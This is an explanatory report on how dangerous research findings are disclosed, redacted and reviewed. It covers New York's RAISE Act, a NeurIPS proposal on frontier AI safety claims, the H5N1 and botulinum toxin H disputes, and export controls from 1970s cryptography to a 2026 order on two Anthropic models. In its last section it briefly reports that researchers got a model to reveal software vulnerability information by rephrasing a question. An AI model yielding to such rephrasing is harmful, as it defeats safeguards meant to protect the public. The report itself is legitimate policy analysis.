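New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amendments as aligning the act with California's law. According to the law firm Davis Polk, developers will have to file disclosures, publish detailed risk management documents and report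 safety incidents, with the heaviest duties falling on the largest companies. The main difference from California's law is that New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, can write further rules as well as enforce the act.

### Who checks a redaction

California doesn't require anyone to review the redacted text before the developer publishes the rest. The developer decides whether a redaction is necessary and writes the justification. The attorney general can investigate afterwards and seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. The five-year retention rule preserves the evidence for an investigation, but someone must first suspect a problem. Employees may be the most likely to raise the alarm, and SB 53 protects those who report serious dangers.

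California officials see some information that the public does not. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The office reviews these reports and can share them with other parts of government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. It does not routinely receive unredacted model reports.

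The AI Office is better placed because its staff can compare a developer's public summary with the full report. Since August 2026, under the AI Act's timetable, the Commission has also been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine developers. But the Code does not require the AI Office to approve each removal or tell the public whether it agrees, so European readers of a summary know only that a regulator could have objected.

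New York's regulator could close some of this gap by specifying what a redaction note must contain or by inspecting a sample of full texts. Neither measure would cover information that a developer never wrote down for publication. SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments, but it doesn't require developers to report the number of questions or the graders' qualifications. A developer can omit these facts without a visible redaction, just as a company can leave its training methods out of a prospectus.

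### A proposal for claims at NeurIPS

Scientific conferences could set stricter terms for the claims they publish. In May 2026, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues proposed this for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. They argue that the field has its standards backwards, because the claims with the greatest consequences are often the hardest to reproduce.

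Under the proposal, researchers would submit an inventory of every safety claim in their paper about a highly capable model. A statement that a model refused 94% of harmful requests would count as a safety claim if the researchers used it to argue that the model was ready for release, but not if they only reported it. Researchers who tested for certain dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, would have to submit an inventory regardless of what they found.

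For each claim, the researchers would state which version of the model they tested, in what setting and with which safeguards. They would also list the evidence a reviewer needs and choose one of three levels of disclosure:

| Level | Who can examine the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | Strong but qualified conclusions |
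| Restricted | Nobody outside | Background only, never a claim that a model is below a danger threshold |

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imaginary model. Its developer claims that the model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 secret prompts about weapons. A confidential panel sees the prompts and scoring rules and finds the claim adequately supported, with caveats, including that the automated grader disagreed with human graders on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample and that nobody had tested the model with the software that lets it act as an agent. If that disagreement rate held for the full set, human graders would disagree with about 190 of the 2,400 verdicts. The public would learn the panel's finding and caveats without seeing any of the prompts.

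The same developer reports 90 days of use without a worsening pattern of incidents, but cannot share the records even in confidence. It may therefore mention the claim as background, but not as a reason to release the model.

Some evidence is too dangerous to share openly. The controlled level handles most such cases by letting reviewers examine the evidence in private, as medical ethics boards already do with patients' records. When even private review is impossible, the proposal requires a weaker claim, because a conference cannot vouch for evidence that nobody independent has seen. This may be hard on a developer whose secret evidence is excellent.

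Confidential reviewers could leak material or favour companies they know. Vishwarupe and colleagues would require secure systems, access logs and fixed terms, and would exclude anyone who had recently written papers with the researchers under review or taken money from their employer. These precautions are sensible, but they shrink an already small pool of experts. The panel would start with at most five papers a year, each taking 40 to 60 hours of work. Anthropic already gives outside reviewers less heavily redacted versions of its risk reports, so at least one developer accepts that reviewers can see more than the public does.

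Another objection is that a model may behave differently in use than in a test, however carefully others reproduce the test. The proposal cannot remove that problem, but it would require researchers to say which conditions they tested, so that readers could see which conditions the evidence does not cover.

Companies might also respond to stricter rules by publishing elsewhere, as Nature's editors feared when they accepted AlphaFold 3 without its code. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that a company could still submit its paper with a narrower claim, and that readers can learn something about a claim from a company's inability to share the evidence even in confidence. The withheld evidence may still be good, though.

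The strongest objection to the proposal is that AI companies do not need NeurIPS. A company can announce in its own report on release day that a model is safe, as OpenAI did with o3, and no conference rule would have required changes to that report. The proposal's defenders can reply that companies value peer review and regulators give it weight, which is true of some research.

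## Dual-use biology: the H5N1 papers and botulinum toxin H

The NeurIPS proposal depends on vetted people examining dangerous evidence in confidence. In December 2011 the US government accepted advice to handle two bird-flu papers in roughly that way, then found it had no means of doing so. Two years later, scientists in California withheld the genetic sequence of a toxin that they believed no existing medicine could stop. An existing medicine could stop it, but this took longer to establish because the scientists were reluctant to share the bacterium that made the toxin.

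### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 is a type of bird flu that rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) cites World Health Organization figures of 454 deaths among 860 confirmed human cases since 2003. The virus did not spread reliably from person to person, and in 2006 an expert panel convened by NIH made it a priority to find out how it might start doing so. NIH then funded Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo. By 2011 each had made a form of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

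Health officials could use the results to recognise a dangerous virus in wild birds, and an attacker might use them to make one. The government therefore consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts it had created after the anthrax letters of 2001. The board's only power was to give advice when the health department asked for it.

Eight board members received the papers by courier on 12 October with orders to destroy them after the review, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. The whole board soon joined the review. On 21 November, after more than 24 hours of conference calls, it recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. It had never before recommended such a restriction. Arturo Casadevall,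 a microbiologist on the board, disliked redaction in principle but decided that the work was too easy to repeat.

The board announced its advice on 20 December. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* quotes the board as asking the journals to leave out "details that could enable replication of the experiments" by people who meant harm. Other flu scientists needed those details to check the results and build on them, so the advice made sense only if someone could share the details with them privately.

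### No way to share the details

The editors of Nature and Science put off a decision until the government explained how genuine researchers would obtain the missing passages, which it could not do. John Steinbruner, a security expert at the University of Maryland, had studied a similar scenario about five years earlier and concluded that the government would need a system for releasing such information to vetted users. He said his group had told the NSABB this, to no effect. The board itself had called for a strategy on restricted publication in 2007, but little came of that either. Paul Keim, the microbiologist who chaired the board, told Scientific American that working out how to distribute the information was "not our job".

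In February 2012 the WHO convened a group of mostly flu researchers, who recommended publishing both papers in full. They also concluded that nobody could build a sharing system quickly, according to *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) from CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota news service. The obstacles included export rules, such as those the Dutch government was applying to Fouchier's paper, and freedom-of-information laws abroad.

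Diplomacy made redaction even harder, because countries had agreed through the WHO only a year earlier, after long negotiations, to share flu samples and information. Officials in countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, saw redaction as a decision to keep the results from them.

When the NSABB met again in late March, redaction was no longer practical, so members could only support full publication or oppose publication altogether. Keim and several colleagues said afterwards that they would still have preferred controlled access. The votes therefore do not show how many members thought the details were safe for everyone to read.

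### Whether the data were "immediately enabling"

The board spent two days on the revised papers. Members read them for two hours, received a classified security briefing and reportedly questioned Fouchier for another two hours. By then the researchers had made clear that the altered viruses did not necessarily kill the ferrets, which some people had not understood in the autumn. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to support publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper once he had made some scientific clarifications.

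The two sides disagreed most sharply about whether Fouchier's data were "immediately enabling", meaning that someone could soon use them to endanger the public. The majority thought they were not, because the mutations he described did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly deadly and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought the virus did spread as Fouchier claimed and seemed as dangerous as the natural strain it came from, which was known to kill people. Kawaoka's paper worried the minority less because he had worked with less virulent strains.

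They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected the data to help officials judge which wild viruses were most threatening and which vaccines to stockpile. It feared that secrecy would damage the international cooperation that flu monitoring relies on. The minority replied that wild viruses might evolve differently from those in the laboratory, so watching for Fouchier's mutations could distract from more important ones. It added that existing monitoring was too slow to catch a highly contagious strain before it spread.

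The minority had a good point about timing. If the data could not yet be used for monitoring, most of the benefit of publishing lay in the future, while an attacker could start work on publication day. But this matters only if the data were dangerous, and the members had no decisive evidence on that question. Keim said that even the 12 who voted to publish were uneasy about how dangerous the virus was.

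These reviewers had far more information than Roland Dunbrack did when he reviewed AlphaFold 3 without its code. They had the full papers and could question the researchers in person, and they still split two to one. Confidential access let them judge the evidence, but they could not know from it how a virus tested in ferrets would behave in people.

Some of those who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper also thought the review was unfair. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said he had too little time to assess new data that nobody had peer-reviewed. Michael Osterholm, who directs CIDRAP, complained in a leaked letter that officials had arranged the meeting to favour publication. The NIH official who ran the board disagreed.

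NIH had a stake in the outcome. It had paid for the research, and it also managed the board and funded some of its members. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who favoured publishing both papers, admitted that the risk of offending NIH had crossed his mind, but said he followed his conscience. Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute for infectious diseases, called the idea of retaliation "preposterous". Housing the board outside NIH would have avoided the question, though no one has shown that fear of offending NIH changed a vote.

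The majority's one limit was that Fouchier's paper should not include any further information that would allow someone to build a virus both highly deadly and airborne between mammals. Fouchier had told the board about another, unpublished result, and Osterholm wrote that members had "just kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript". The two papers appeared in May and June 2012.

### Acting before the experiment

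Both sides agreed that the board had become involved too late. The NSABB argued that institutions should identify and manage dual-use problems early in the research, not after it, "let alone when a manuscript is ready for publication". By the time the board saw Fouchier's paper, the virus already existed and he had described it at a conference in Malta. Suppressing a finished result can also draw attention to it. Lewis and colleagues point out that a public row over whether to release information shows attackers which approaches experts fear most.

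A funder that spots the danger in a proposal can ask for a safer experiment or refuse to pay for the work before the scientists have spent years on it. Nobody did this for H5N1 in 2006. Robert Webster, a virologist on the panel that set the research priorities, said the panel had looked closely at laboratory safety but that dual-use concerns "didn't really surface". Keim thought they should have. An influential report had already listed seven kinds of experiment that needed close scrutiny, and the H5N1 projects fitted at least two, because they changed which animals a virus could infect and made it spread more easily.

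On 29 March, while the board was meeting, the government issued a policy requiring federal agencies to identify and monitor such projects. Keim objected that it did not require a review by people with no stake in the result.

The board did not think early review would be enough. It expected researchers would soon produce other findings that were too dangerous to publish widely but important for some scientists to see, and it urged the government to build a controlled-access system quickly. Microsoft researchers later set up a working system for a single paper.

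### A toxin found in a sick baby

Early review can do little about a danger that nobody is looking for. Botulinum toxin, which certain bacteria produce, is the most poisonous substance known. By 1970 scientists had identified seven types, labelled A to G, and antitoxins exist for all of them. In October 2013 Stephen Arnon and colleagues at the California Department of Public Health reported an eighth, which they called type H. They had found it in a sample from a baby with botulism, and in their tests none of the available antitoxins stopped it.

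The researchers who discovered botulinum toxin H published two papers about it in the Journal of Infectious Diseases but withheld its genetic sequence because they feared someone could use the sequence to make the toxin. The journal normally requires authors to put such sequences in a public database. Its deputy editor, David Hooper, said in CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* that the journal would publish the sequence once an antitoxin existed.

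In an editorial accompanying the papers, Relman placed the sequence in a "gray area" where open release might be dangerous but formal classification could hinder work on a treatment. He thought the authors' approach had merit, but warned that withholding could only help temporarily and would harm science if researchers did it casually or often.

Other scientists asked why the papers had to come out before there was an antitoxin. One of the journal's reviewers agreed that releasing the sequence immediately was too risky, but advised the authors to wait a year or two and then publish everything. The reviewer thought the paper offered little to medicine or biodefence without the sequence. "Why rush now?" Fouchier asked in an interview with the health reporter Helen Branswell. Hooper replied that scientists needed to know about the toxin. Gilberto Chavez, an official at the California department,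 told Scientific American that an antitoxin would require work by many partners and that even partial publication would speed it up.

Some of the most obvious partners could not get the bacterial strain when they asked for it. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014), based partly on emails obtained under California's public records law, reported that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first requested it in 2011. Officials from several agencies, who wanted to test existing and experimental treatments, asked again when they met Arnon in May 2012. That September a frustrated NIH official wrote to Arnon that without a live strain he would "simply declare defeat". The CDC received the strain in January 2014.

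Andreas Rummel, a toxin researcher at Hannover Medical School, asked for the sequence and says Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. Rummel doubted that the sequence alone would help anyone make a weapon. He said even part of it would have helped laboratories around the world diagnose patients poisoned by the new toxin.

### Who wanted the sequence kept secret

In *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, George Korch of the US health department wrote that the government had not seen the papers, had no power to approve them and had not recommended withholding the sequence (Korch, 2014). He was correcting the impression that security officials had weighed the danger and supported the omission. The journal's editors had given that impression by writing that the authors had consulted several federal agencies and "received approval" to publish without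 the sequence.

The California department had also told journalists that it was acting at the request of federal agencies. It withdrew that statement in April 2014 and said it regretted the error. Arnon had privately told the journal's editors the same thing months earlier, after a newspaper quoted him as saying that federal advice on the sequence was clear, a quotation he called "bogus".

For about six months, readers had the wrong information about who had made the decision. They would reasonably trust a decision by intelligence and health agencies more than one by the scientists who made the discovery. Arnon's fear of misuse may still have been sincere. Leonard Smith, an army scientist and a friend of Arnon's, thought it was, although he also wished the government had received the strain two years sooner.

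As a state employee, Arnon also worried about California's public records law, under which anyone could request the sequence. He encouraged the editors to defend the omission in print because their support might help in a dispute. He expected hackers to look for the sequence, so his team deleted emails that might contain sensitive information and kept the sequence off its hard drives.

### How the claim came apart

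Even without the sequence, an expert could find weaknesses in the papers. In *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H* (2014), Eric Johnson, who had studied botulinum toxins at the University of Wisconsin for 30 years, pointed out that the strain produced two toxins, whose effects were very hard to tell apart in the tests the authors had used. He also asked whether anyone had confirmed that the antitoxins worked properly. He thought the published results suggested a hybrid of types A and F, but he could not prove it. He complained that other laboratories could not judge the discovery without the strain or the sequence. The California department chose not to reply to his letter.

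The CDC could test the claim once it had the strain. In June 2015 a team from the CDC and the University of Wisconsin reported that a licensed antitoxin, which combines antitoxins against all seven known types, completely neutralised the toxin in mice and in nerve cells. The team concluded that "type H" was a variant of type A with a hybrid structure. In an interview carried by the radio station KRCU (2014), Robert Tauxe of the CDC had compared the toxin to a pair of scissors on a penknife. The blade that damages nerves resembled type F, but the handle, which the immune system recognises, was very similar to type A, so an antitoxin against type A could still recognise it.

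The two teams probably reached different results because they used different antitoxins. Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC work, told CIDRAP that the California team had used an older Defense Department product that may have lost some of its strength. She called this "just my guess". Her explanation is consistent with Johnson's question about whether the antitoxins worked, but nobody appears to have confirmed it.

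The correction depended on sharing the strain without making it public. US law restricts who can hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the CDC and other approved laboratories obtained the strain under those rules. Scientists had no similarly established way to share a description of one of the bacterium's genes.

Arnon's team and the journal had decided to withhold the sequence until someone developed an antitoxin. A suitable one already existed, but the people best placed to discover this were waiting for the strain, which took more than two years to reach the CDC. Within a year of its arrival, scientists at the Food and Drug Administration, who knew of the CDC's early results, considered the risk low enough to publish the sequence. Lewis and colleagues conclude that too much caution about dangerous information can make it harder to find out how dangerous it is.

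### Keim's assessment and California's reply

Keim, who no longer chaired the NSABB, reviewed the episode in a commentary published with the correction. He thought the California scientists had behaved responsibly by recognising the danger themselves, and that the journal had found an effective solution. It had warned the world about the toxin without telling anyone how to make it, and approved laboratories were then able to check the claim.

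That is a fair judgement of the redaction, given what the researchers believed in 2013. It is harder to credit the redaction with preventing harm, because doctors could have treated the poisoning with an existing product. The published warning was wrong on its most frightening point and went uncorrected for 20 months.

Keim was more critical of how the strain was shared. He and others thought laboratories could have received it sooner, perhaps before the papers came out. He wrote that it was unethical to obstruct competing researchers for "personal, professional or commercial motives", and that excessive regulation could also slow work on treatments. He also objected to withholding the whole sequence from everyone. The California team could have sent it to other researchers under confidentiality agreements, as hospitals and banks do with sensitive records. Instead, other scientists had to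 work out the sequence again from the strain.

To prevent abuse, Keim suggested giving such data to a third party with no stake in the research, or setting a date by which the authors must release it. A neutral custodian would have helped here because Arnon's team was deciding on requests from scientists in its own field. A release date would have put pressure on everyone to test the toxin promptly. With a worse hazard, though, the date might arrive before a defence was available, so someone, possibly the same custodian, would need the authority to postpone it.

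The California department told CIDRAP in a short reply that it does not usually identify agents that may be new or important to national security, that there was no immediate threat, and that it therefore "chose to proceed carefully". It had since handed control of the strain to the federal government. Inexperience is a believable explanation for the delay, but federal agencies had been offering to test the strain since before the papers were written. The claim that there was no immediate threat is also an odd defence, because the authors had justified the secrecy by citing an urgent threat.

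### US policy in 2026

The US government now focuses mostly on the stage before research begins, as the NSABB had urged. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, replaces the 2012 policy and its successors. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a biological agent more harmful in any of seven ways and could have serious consequences for society, which can include an information hazard.

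Before applying for federal money, scientists must state in writing whether their project falls or might fall under the ban, and their institution must certify the answer. If the work could produce a banned result, a single national review body must first examine the plans and advise the funder. The body can also audit up to a quarter of the statements from scientists who say their work raises no such concern. An institution can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years if a statement is false.

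The review body's members must have no conflicts of interest, which partly addresses Keim's objection to the 2012 policy. But federal agencies will set up the body and officials will sit on it, so it will be more independent of the researchers than of the government.

Both H5N1 projects would probably have gone to this body, and the government might have refused to fund them. The toxin work probably would not have, because the California scientists found type H in a patient and were not trying to make anything more dangerous. The policy does little about such discoveries. It says journals "should consider" procedures for reviewing risky papers, and it requires authors to describe their precautions if a journal asks. It does not create the national system for sharing sensitive results that the NSABB called for in 2012. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences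 Research* (2026), the health department's summary, states that the government does not intend to impede publication.

The ban also does not cover purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless the research involves a country, institution or person on a government list. The policy does apply to anyone who plans to use federal money to make one of these agents in a laboratory.

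Scientists gave the policy a mixed reception. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes a statement from the American Society for Microbiology, which said that the policy defines several categories of research broadly and that shutting them down would hamper the response to future outbreaks. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules feared the vague wording would cause confusion.

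Agencies had until mid-October to set up the review body and until mid-November to publish detailed guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps projects that officials had already flagged on hold until both are in place. In the second half of November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still described those projects as paused and told institutions to watch for the guidance.

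## Export controls on research: from cryptography to AI models

The 2026 US policy on dangerous pathogens relies mostly on federal funding, so it has little effect on scientists who do not need that funding. Export controls apply regardless of who funds the research. Governments wrote them to keep weapons and sensitive equipment from rivals, but they also cover the knowledge needed to make these things. A researcher can therefore break export law by sending an email or teaching a student.

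### How knowledge becomes an export

The US has two main sets of export rules. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and the "technical data" behind them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods with both civilian and military uses and the "technology", or information, needed to develop, produce or use them. Under both, showing controlled information to a foreign national inside the US counts as an export, called a "deemed export". A professor at a US university may therefore need a licence to explain a controlled process to a doctoral student from China, but not to an American student.

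Two exemptions keep most university research outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The first covers published information, meaning unclassified technology that the public can get without restriction, for example in a library, at an open conference or on the internet (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). It also lets scientists send a manuscript to journal editors or reviewers in any country if they aim to publish it.

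The second exemption is for fundamental research. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines this as research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and on which they have accepted no restrictions for commercial or security reasons. The exemption covers only the results, so a controlled chip design that a company lends a laboratory for an experiment stays controlled even if the laboratory publishes everything it finds.

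### When a sponsor can veto publication

Research meant for publication is exempt from export controls because withholding results from a foreign student achieves little if anyone will be able to read them in a journal next year. A laboratory that agrees to keep its results secret loses the exemption because this reasoning no longer applies.

A sponsor can still review papers, but only to protect patent rights, with no more than a temporary delay, or to remove confidential information that it gave the researchers. For example, a company that pays a university to study heat-resistant coatings can ask for 30 days to take its own data out of each paper without ending the exemption. If it asks for the right to approve each paper, the exemption lapses, even if the company never intends to refuse. The university must then check whether the rules control any of the results and whether any foreign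 member of the laboratory needs a licence, though often nobody does.

Universities take care not to lose the exemption. Florida International University warns in *Controlled Information & Fundamental Research* that even a general requirement to hold papers "pending review" disqualifies a project. The University of California forbids its employees to accept such limits, even in a spoken side agreement.

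The EAR treat companies the same way. The rules can cover a training method that an AI developer keeps as a trade secret, but they stop applying once the developer publishes it. A developer might therefore need a licence to show a controlled method to a foreign reviewer in confidence, but not to post it online. The EAR may be a good reason to withhold the method from that reviewer, but usually not a good reason to leave it unpublished. The State Department has been stricter about arms data, arguing that people need its permission to make such data public.

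### The warning to cryptographers

American cryptographers in the 1970s had little idea what they could publish. Cryptography had been almost entirely a government field, and export law treated its military uses as munitions. In 1976 Martin Hellman of Stanford University and his student Whitfield Diffie published the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate secretly without first exchanging a secret key.

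In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) to warn that papers like Hellman's might break arms-export law. The IEEE had published Hellman's work and was about to hold a conference where Hellman and his students would present more. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters found that he worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that a Senate committee later concluded he had acted on his own.

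According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), Hellman had tried to avoid a clash by asking NSA staff which areas of research to stay out of, but they would not tell him. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal but warned Hellman that, if a court found him guilty, the university could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. At the conference in October, Hellman presented papers for two of his students, who stood on stage with him, because the lawyer thought a tenured professor could better withstand a long court case. The government prosecuted nobody. In 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that using the arms rules to stop private researchers from disclosing cryptographic ideas would be unconstitutional.

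George Davida of the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee had more trouble than Hellman, who had published first and remained free to discuss his work. Davida's university applied for a patent on his encryption device before publication, and in 1978 the patent office ordered him to keep the device secret or face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The office gave no reason, end date or way to appeal, and withdrew the order that June after protests.

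### Voluntary review by the NSA

Bobby Ray Inman, who became the NSA's director in the summer of 1977, first sought a law to restrict cryptography research. When that failed, he turned to persuasion. A group that included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel considered and rejected compulsory review of papers, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt they couldn't judge whether secrecy was needed.

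The group proposed a voluntary trial instead. Researchers would send a paper to the NSA at the same time as to a journal. The NSA would promptly return it with any objections and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to comply. Davida cast the only vote against, fearing that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

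By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and raised security concerns about two, which it settled with the authors. By 1984 it had received about 200 and challenged nine. The authors changed six of those and withdrew three. The NSA still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might be published, since authors didn't have to wait for its verdict.

The system suited a small field. Wallerstein counted a few dozen researchers publishing fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA had experts who could judge their work. AI conferences now receive tens of thousands of papers a year, and no agency is as far ahead of AI researchers as the NSA was of those cryptographers.

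Accounts differ on whether the arrangement lasted. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" after about a decade as uses for cryptography multiplied. But the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes it as still in effect, with few requests for changes and no apparent lasting harm to research. Both could be right if the NSA never formally closed the system but researchers gradually stopped using it.

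Inman's worst fears did not come true. Decades later, the former NSA director recalled that foreign governments had adopted the new methods more slowly than he expected, and said that in hindsight he would have cared more about how quickly companies could get good encryption. He had little reason to flatter his old critics, so his change of mind is fairly strong evidence that the NSA had underestimated the value of open research.

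### Objections to grant proposals

The NSA also tried to influence research before it began. From 1977, the National Science Foundation (NSF) sent the NSA cryptography proposals for comment but would not accept objections without reasons. In 1980, the NSA objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the RSA encryption system, and suggested that they discuss funding with the NSA instead.

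The NSF funded both Adleman and Rivest. Adleman's grant required him to report any results that might need classification and to delay publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them. Rivest's employer, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to that wording, partly because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts. It negotiated different terms.

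Years earlier, the NSA had missed its best chance to intervene when it approved the grant that Rivest later used to develop RSA. According to an internal NSA history, his proposal was "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". Rivest may not have known what he would discover, but because the proposal did not describe the danger, even expert officials could not assess it.

### The Dutch licence case

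In 2012 the Dutch government used export law against Fouchier's H5N1 paper. European rules required a licence to send technical information about dangerous flu viruses outside the European Union, and Fouchier wanted to publish in *Science*, an American journal. On 7 March the Dutch health minister told parliament that Fouchier needed a licence, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012).

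Fouchier at first vowed to "never apply for an export permit on a scientific manuscript". The possible penalty was six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He applied under protest, and the government granted the licence on 27 April.

His employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, then went to court to establish that scientists did not need licences to publish, arguing that the European rules exempted basic research and information already in the public domain. In September 2013 a district court sided with the government. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reports that the court considered making H5N1 airborne "a practical goal" that went beyond basic research.

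Fouchier had described his work as basic research that would also help with flu monitoring, vaccines and drugs. Funders and journals welcome claims of such benefits, but under the district court's approach a practical aim can disqualify research from the exemption.

In July 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling without deciding who was right. Fouchier had applied for and received a licence, so the judges held that the lower court had had no case to hear. The decision removed a precedent that Erasmus opposed, but did not establish the principle it wanted. A scientist who obtains a licence may therefore be unable to challenge the requirement, and refusing to apply risks prosecution. Under the EAR, Fouchier could have sent the manuscript to a foreign journal without a licence.

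### The Roth case

John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, went to prison for breaking arms-export rules. He was working on an Air Force project to control drones with plasma devices on their wings, under a contract held by a small local company, and the rules covered the project's data. Roth gave two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, access to controlled material, and in 2006 he took project files on a trip to China.

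A jury convicted Roth on 18 counts in 2008, and a judge sentenced him to four years. He argued on appeal that prosecutors should have had to prove he knew the data was on the government's list of controlled arms. The appeals court disagreed in 2011, holding that it was enough to prove he knew his conduct was illegal. A university export officer had warned him about the rules, so he could not easily claim ignorance. Prosecutors did not have to show that China or Iran had gained anything.

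Roth himself received the penalty, although many professors would see sharing data with their own students as ordinary teaching. His case gives researchers good reason to ask about export restrictions before they accept money or recruit students.

### How defence funders review restricted proposals

Defence funders try to settle in advance which research will be restricted. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, asks applicants whether they expect to do fundamental research, then decides for itself. A university can take the open part of a project while a company does the restricted part.

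Applicants divide their documents in a similar way. They submit the unclassified proposal through the usual system and send any classified annex through approved channels to officials with security clearances. They mark the title page and each page containing trade secrets with a standard notice that the government may use the data only to evaluate the proposal. Small businesses applying to the Defense Department also write an abstract without secrets, which the department can publish if it funds them.

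DARPA lets outside contractors help with reviews if they sign confidentiality agreements and do no DARPA-funded technical research themselves. Such reviewers can examine the full method and have less reason to steal it. But requiring clearances and independence also excludes many of the people best able to find a mistake.

Once work begins, each technical report carries a label that determines who may read it, from the general public to only people the responsible office approves. Research under such limits can regain the fundamental research exemption once the researchers have satisfied the government's controls and are free to publish.

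When only officials and their contractors see the work, other officials have to do most of the oversight. Inspectors general can investigate waste or favouritism, and members of Congress can question agency heads, but both are less likely to notice a badly designed experiment. Competing scientists often find such errors, as they did with botulinum toxin H, but they need access to the evidence.

### Export controls on two Anthropic models

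In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two AI models that Anthropic had just released, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) cites media reports that Amazon researchers got Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and that Amazon had told the White House about this. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic but also sells rival models.

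On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to the two models, including its own foreign employees in the US. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce often uses such letters for chip exports to particular Chinese buyers, but had never issued one this broad.

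*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two new legal steps. Commerce treated an AI model itself as controlled technology and use of the model over the internet as an export. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give BIS the power to control such use. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, although the letter applied to all foreigners worldwide.

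On 26 June Commerce let approved organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5. Four days later it withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong users.

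Outsiders had little basis for judging whether the order was justified, because the government published neither the order nor its evidence at the time. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said rival models could find the same ones. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability normal for any model built to write secure code. Officials may have known something more alarming, but they did not show it to those who disagreed. The order would also have required foreign evaluators to get a licence before testing the models, although independent tests were an obvious way to settle the dispute.

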